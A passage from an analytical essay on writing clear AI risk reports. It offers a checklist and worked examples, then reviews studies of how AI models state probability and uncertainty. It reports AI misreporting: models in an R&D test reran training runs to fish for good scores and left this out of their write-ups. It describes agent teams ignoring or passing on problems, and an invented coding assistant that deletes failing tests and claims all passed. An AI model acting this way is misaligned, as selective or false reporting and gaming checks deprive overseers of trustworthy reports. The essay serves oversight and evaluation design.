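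Even if warnings about jobs and children do win more support, that support may not extend to rules on extinction risk. A law protecting children from chatbots, for example, would do nothing about the CB-2 threshold. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure on everyday harms to create demand for broader regulation, and it might. But officials already look for the interest behind a warning, and they may notice that campaigners are talking about jobs in order to get rules about extinction.

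The survey did not ask what persuades officials, but an official needs to know what is changing, how strong the evidence is and which decision is theirs. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a reasonable example. It tells policymakers that AI models keep getting better at biological tasks, and explains that some newer models score lower than older ones only because they refuse risky questions. It then calmly asks for something a government can do, which is to develop ways to spot a dangerous jump early through federal action.

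Urgent language doesn't commit anyone to anything either. De and colleagues found that developers described catastrophic risks freely, comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation, and that this helped present them as the experts who should manage the danger. Readers should judge a document's commitments separately from how frightening it is.

Officials and the public need different texts, but these should differ only in their examples and in what they ask readers to do. A text for parents might discuss schools, for example, while one for ministers discusses budgets. Both should give the same probability, severity and date, because journalists will read both and officials read newspapers. If the public version is alarming and the official one is soothing, readers will have reason to distrust both.

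### A checklist

A writer can go through these questions before publishing, and a reader can use them to decide how seriously to take a report.

1. Who is it for? Look for an office that could act. "Policymakers" and "stakeholders" don't count.
2. What exactly might happen, and by when?
3. How likely is it, as a figure with a range?
4. How bad would the usual case be, and the worst case, and how likely is each?
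5. What does the estimate rest on, and which test would change it most?
6. Does the summary give the same rating as the detailed section?
7. Which result would trigger action, and did the author publish it before running the tests?
8. Who decides whether the trigger has been reached, and can anyone outside check?
9. What should the reader do, and what would it cost?
10. Who has to reply, by what date, and must they act or explain?
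11. When does the assessment expire?
12. Could the paragraph appear in another organisation's report without changes? If so, it needs rewriting.

### A full rewrite

Suppose a developer is about to release an invented model called Model K, which is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The draft risk report contains this paragraph:

> Model K demonstrates enhanced capabilities that could potentially be misused in certain cyber contexts. While we cannot rule out the possibility of significant harm, we currently assess overall risk as low. We remain committed to responsible deployment and will continue to work with stakeholders to monitor emerging risks.

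It fails nearly every question on the list. The writer first picks a reader, the official in charge of computer security for the country's hospitals, because hospitals are the most likely victims. The writer then estimates the probability of a successful attack. Judging by how criminals have misused earlier models, the writer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will get past the safeguards and try Model K on a hospital and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that one of those attempts would succeed. Multiplying the two gives 10 per cent. More optimistic guesses of 30 and 10 per cent give 3 per cent, and more pessimistic guesses of 70 and 35 per cent give about 25 per cent.

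> To the health ministry's head of cyber security: Unless hospitals prepare, there is about a 10 per cent chance that criminals using Model K will shut down a hospital's computers for more than a day within a year of its release on 1 June. The true figure is probably between 3 and 25 per cent. The attack would most likely hit one hospital and cost about £20 million. There is about a 1 per cent chance that it would spread through a shared software supplier to 30 hospitals and cost about £600 million. In our tests, Model K broke into 6 of 40 simulated hospital networks without human help, and our previous model broke into one. We have not tried Model K against a real hospital's defences, and a two-week exercise with your staff would improve our estimate more than any other test. Please tell us by 1 April whether you will run that exercise and, if not, publish your reason. We will keep the model's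 network tools switched off until 1 July so that hospitals can install the supplier's security update. If Model K breaks into 10 of the 40 networks in a later test, or police confirm that criminals have used it against a hospital, our head of security will switch the tools off within 24 hours for every customer we have not vetted. If the tools are not switched off by then, we will publish the reason the same day. This assessment expires on 1 December.

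The new version is much longer, and a lawyer would probably object to most of it. But its figures let the reader check whether the month's delay is worthwhile. The average loss is 0.09 × £20 million + 0.01 × £600 million = £7.8 million. If the security update halves the risk, the delay saves £3.9 million on average, so it is just worthwhile if it costs the developer £3 million in sales. At the low end of the range, it would save only about £1.2 million, less than the lost sales. The exercise could therefore change the decision, so the ministry has a good reason to run it. Because the hospitals would gain from the delay while the developer paid for it, the ministry should get the promise to wait in writing.

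## Risk reports written by AI models

AI models now do part of the work that the writer of the Model K warning did by hand. Doctors, bankers and lawyers use them to summarise documents and to explain the output of other software. AI developers also use them on safety questions; Anthropic has run nine automated researchers in parallel to study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now succeed on most training-run checks but still fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks.

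A finding may therefore pass through several models before a person reads it, and it can change or disappear on the way. An agent may never look for the problem, or may see it and leave it to another agent. The write-up may leave out failed experiments. A model may replace a probability with a word that doesn't fit it, and a summary may then drop the word.

### Turning numbers into words

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether language models can describe a risk that somebody else has already estimated. They simulated forecasts from a prediction program, each a list of 100 estimates of the same risk, such as 8, 6 and 12 per cent. The centre of the list gave the likelihood, and the spread gave the forecast's uncertainty. They used ten levels of each, which made 100 combinations.

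Nine models had to describe each forecast with one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven uncertainty terms, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers put the same numbers into six settings: floods, cancer, severe allergic reactions to a drug, a bet, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights. They repeated each prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is), for a total of 60,000 prompts per model.

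Consistency measured how often a model gave the same word for the same prompt. The calibration score measured only whether stronger words went with higher numbers. The researchers took every pair of forecasts that a model had described with different words and calculated the share in which the stronger word went with the higher number. They then multiplied this share by log(words used) / log(7), a penalty for unused words.

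Suppose a model calls risks of 5, 15 and 45 per cent "unlikely" and risks of 35 and 65 per cent "likely". Matching each "unlikely" risk with each "likely" one gives six pairs. Only the pair of 45 and 35 is in the wrong order, so the share of correctly ordered pairs is 5/6. The model used two of the seven words, so its score is 5/6 × log(2)/log(7), or about 0.30.

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Calibration, likelihood | Calibration, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
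|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral (7) | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 (7) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 (7) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

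Most of the models were consistent but poorly calibrated. A user who checks an answer by asking again will usually get the same word, and may trust it more as a result. GPT-5.4 was the exception on likelihood, where it matched each level of risk to one word every time. Every model did badly on uncertainty. None used all seven terms, and all kept to a few mild ones, such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the spread.

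To test whether the models were struggling to summarise a list of 100 numbers, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues put the exact statistics in the prompt. No model's scores improved, and several small models did slightly worse, so the models seem to struggle with choosing the words. The test is less conclusive for uncertainty, because the statistic was a "hypothetical prior sample size" such as 350, which most people couldn't put into words either.

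The calibration score also checks only the order of the likelihood words, so a model could call a 65 per cent chance "virtually certain" and still get full marks. The researchers therefore also compared the words with published probability ranges. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average and seven other models by 24 to 41, and all nine models tended to overstate likelihood. The score also doesn't distinguish between using too few words and using them in the wrong order. A model that used two words in perfect order would get 0.36, and one that picked among five words at random would average about 0.41, so GPT-5.4's 0.37 for uncertainty doesn't show which fault it had.

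The uncertainty result is probably too harsh. Even the vaguest forecasts were fairly precise. For a risk near 50 per cent, about 95 per cent of the estimates lay within 14 points of the centre, compared with 3 points for the most precise forecasts, and "somewhat certain" fairly describes both. When the researchers scored the same answers against the variance of each forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

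Six of the nine models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than any model a developer would use for a risk report. GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. So the strongest models can probably already match a word to a likelihood, but it is unclear whether they can convey how good the evidence is.

### How sure a model is of its own findings

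In that experiment, the probability came from outside the model. A model that writes up its own tests also has to judge how much to trust its conclusions. Language model researchers call this the model's confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right. They can estimate it without asking the model how confident it is, by having it answer the same question many times and measuring how often the answers agree.

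If a model used "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, readers could learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it. On new questions from the same set, this average was off by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, it was off by 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

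The models kept their hedges in roughly the same order from task to task, but mostly because sentences with no hedge stayed in about the same position in the ranking. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen3 model. So a reader can't assume that "probably" in a model's finding about hacking means the same as "probably" in its finding about biology.

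Asking a model for a percentage doesn't always help. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence in 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The most reliable was the probability that the model assigned internally to its chosen answer, which most users never see. Agreement between repeated answers came second, verbal hedges third and stated percentages last. The models favoured multiples of five, and on questions with four options their stated confidence sometimes fell below 25 per cent, the accuracy of a random guess. They were also better calibrated in English than in most of the other languages.

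Larger models do much better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester did better than any of them. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), which covers 108 diagnostic choices, GPT-5 gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 per cent of the time. But GPT-5 got only about six answers wrong, so that figure is based on very little data.

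All these questions had known answers. Nobody has a similar check on a model's estimate of the chance that criminals will attack a hospital, so a good quiz score is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### Summaries that remove the doubt

Models tend to hedge too little when they summarise, whereas people who write warnings often hedge too much. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models gave broader conclusions than those in the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The worst three did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

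More recent models still do this. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences without changing their meaning. In one example, a chest X-ray report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for the image, and a small model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. Across five models, 38 to 64 per cent of paraphrased scientific findings were either more certain or less certain than the original. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

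The problem was worse when models rewrote findings as news, and larger models did better in only some families. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 per cent of sentences, compared with 75 per cent for the smallest Claude model, while GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family. By the same measure, human-written news stories about the findings changed 24 per cent. These percentages are rough, because another model judged which sentence sounded more certain, and the people who checked its judgements agreed only weakly with one another.

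Repeated paraphrasing can make claims more certain still. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences once, 20 per cent became more certain, and after it had paraphrased its own output five times, the figure was 40 per cent. But for scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite.

Doctors use phrases such as "possible pneumonia" to decide whether to order another scan or start treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 such phrases in 1,200 clinical documents and asked three models to summarise the documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. The models dropped about half the findings, and more in some of the versions for patients. Of the findings they kept, 34 to 46 per cent had the original level of doubt, and roughly two in five became definite statements. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the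 share with the original level of doubt to between 43 and 63 per cent. Some of the apparent errors may come from the rule-based program used to find the phrases, which reviewers judged right 82 per cent of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models, correctly classified the level of doubt 78 per cent of the time when asked directly, but its summaries didn't reliably preserve hedges.

Abstracts can leave out some of a paper's doubt before an AI model summarises it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that one model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) records a 22.8 per cent fall in words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine learning abstracts since language models came into wide use. This is consistent with models editing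 out the hedges but doesn't prove it. An agent that reads only abstracts could therefore understate the doubt about a finding for both reasons.

Several groups are working on fixes. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adds a step that rewrites a model's hedges to match its measured confidence. This worked better than prompting, but the rewritten hedges can only be as accurate as the confidence measurement, and the best measurement requires the model to answer each question many times. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes training models to express their uncertainty more faithfully.

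Figures are easier to preserve in a summary than hedging words. A short program can check that "10 per cent" in the source is still "10 per cent" in the summary, but checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning of "may" requires judgement. The summary also needs to keep the figure's caveat, or it will repeat the mistake of the British planners who replaced "no estimate" with 200 deaths.

### Write-ups that overstate

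A careful summary does not help if the original write-up was misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a training method as good as a recently published human method they had not seen. After adjusting for the extra time its method took, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved none.

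Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and both had noted in their logs that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote in its log that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Both models described their new mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had borrowed from.

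Almost nothing in the write-ups was directly false, so a reader who checked every sentence could still have been misled. Only the logs showed what the models had left out. Two models on one task can't show how common this is, but it matters for risk reports because selective reporting can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is. For example, an agent could rerun a safety test until the model passes, then truthfully report the pass without mentioning the failures.

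### Problems left to another agent

Developers increasingly divide large jobs among teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model, using five Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less.

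The agents had to choose between overspending and missing sepsis cases, which would be fatal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 a patient.

Each team had a manager who split the job into eight parts and eight programmers who each did one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the team's record on a different task.

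Another Claude model then read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, less likely to notice that it was missing sepsis cases, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Some passed the problem to another agent, explained it away or ignored it. Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent's program than for a team's. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to about 4 points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

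The obvious remedies mostly failed on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues tried group chats, reviews of each other's work and reviews focused on safety. They also told every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety or, in another version, to pass any concern to the manager. Only a group chat helped, and only with some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious, though it didn't make them test more.

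Human warnings have failed in similar ways, as with the forwarded emails about famine in Somalia and the Readiness Board set up after Exercise Cygnus. A rule to escalate concerns does not help with problems nobody has looked for. The experiments tested only Claude models, on tasks with deliberately conflicting goals, so a lead may help less in ordinary work.

### A format for reports by models

These failures suggest using a form with fixed fields. Models would fill in most of it, and ordinary software would check it. Suppose a company is about to supply a coding assistant, Model L, to a bank. Testing agents review 500 trial sessions and find ten in which Model L deleted a failing test and then reported that every test had passed.

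| Field | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One event and a period | In the month after release on 1 March, Model L will delete a failing test and faulty code will reach the bank's payment system |
| Probability | A figure and a range, which software copies from the calculation | 18% (4–50%) |
| Confidence | What the figure rests on, and what would change it most | The deletion rate comes from 500 sessions. How often the bank's reviewers miss a deletion is a guess, and a week's trial would measure it |
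| Evidence link | Every run, including failures and repeats | All 500 session logs, the counting script and the calculation |
| Severity | The usual case and the worst, with the probability of the worst | Usually £200,000 in wrong payments; about a 1% chance of £5 million |
| Trigger | A measured level and an action | If five or more of the next 500 sessions contain a deleted test, the launch waits |
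| Owner | One person who can act alone | The release manager, who can delay the launch |
| Deadline | A date for acting or explaining | By 20 February, delay the launch or publish the reason for going ahead |

Model L deletes a test in 2 per cent of sessions, and the agents guess that the bank's reviewers would miss one deletion in 20, so each session has a 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 chance of letting faulty code through. The bank expects 200 sessions in the first month, so the probability that at least one lets faulty code through is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. The range is wide mainly because nobody has measured how often the reviewers miss a deletion.

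The trigger should also distinguish a repaired model from an unrepaired one. If the deletion rate is still 2 per cent, the chance of five or more deletions in 500 sessions is about 97 per cent. If a repair has cut the rate to 0.2 per cent, the chance of five or more deletions, and so of a needless delay, is under 1 per cent.

Software should handle the steps that models do worst. If the company wants a phrase such as "very unlikely" beside the probability, a script can look it up in a fixed table. Each summary should be based on the original form, never on another summary, and a program should reject any summary that changes the event, probability or confidence field. The program can also send back a form that leaves a field empty or gives "the team" as the owner. It can check whether the evidence folder is complete only if the testing system automatically saves every run somewhere the agents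 can't access.

Human authors can use the longer checklist for AI risk reports, because the short form leaves out who would be harmed and what the precaution would cost.

### Planting problems to test the chain

A company can find out whether such reports arrive by planting problems and following them.

1. Choose practice projects that resemble real work, and plant 40 faults whose true probability the testers know. A fault could make a program fail on 2, 10 or 30 per cent of inputs, for example.
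2. Mix in 40 similar projects with no planted fault.
3. Run the whole chain, from the testing agents to the owner's inbox, without marking which projects are tests.
4. For each fault, record the last step it reached.
5. Count a success only if the right owner receives the report before the deadline and the stated probability is within a factor of two of the true one.

The last rule stops a model from passing by giving a range of 0 to 100 per cent. The results might look like this:

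| Step | Faults remaining, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| An agent found the fault | 34 |
| The write-up included it | 29 |
| The summary kept it | 18 |
| The right owner received it in time | 15 |
| The probability was about right | 9 |

In this invented case, the company should start with the summaries, which lost 11 faults, more than any other step. Testing only the testing agents would have given a score of 34 out of 40 and would not have revealed this loss.

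The company needs the 40 clean projects to count false alarms, because an agent that reported a fault in everything would find every planted one. It also needs more planted faults. If 15 of 40 faults got through correctly after it changed the summaries, up from 9, the difference could easily be due to luck. It would have to test each version on about 140 faults to have a good chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.

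Testers can plant only the problems they think of, and the real problem may be different. Britain's Exercise Cygnus simulated a flu pandemic, but the next pandemic was a coronavirus. An agent may also report a planted fault more diligently if it can tell that the project is a test. Using old faults that people missed in real projects would help with both problems, though the testers would have to work out each fault's true probability from the records. The owners shouldn't know which reports are planted either, so that the company can also count how many owners reply by the deadline.
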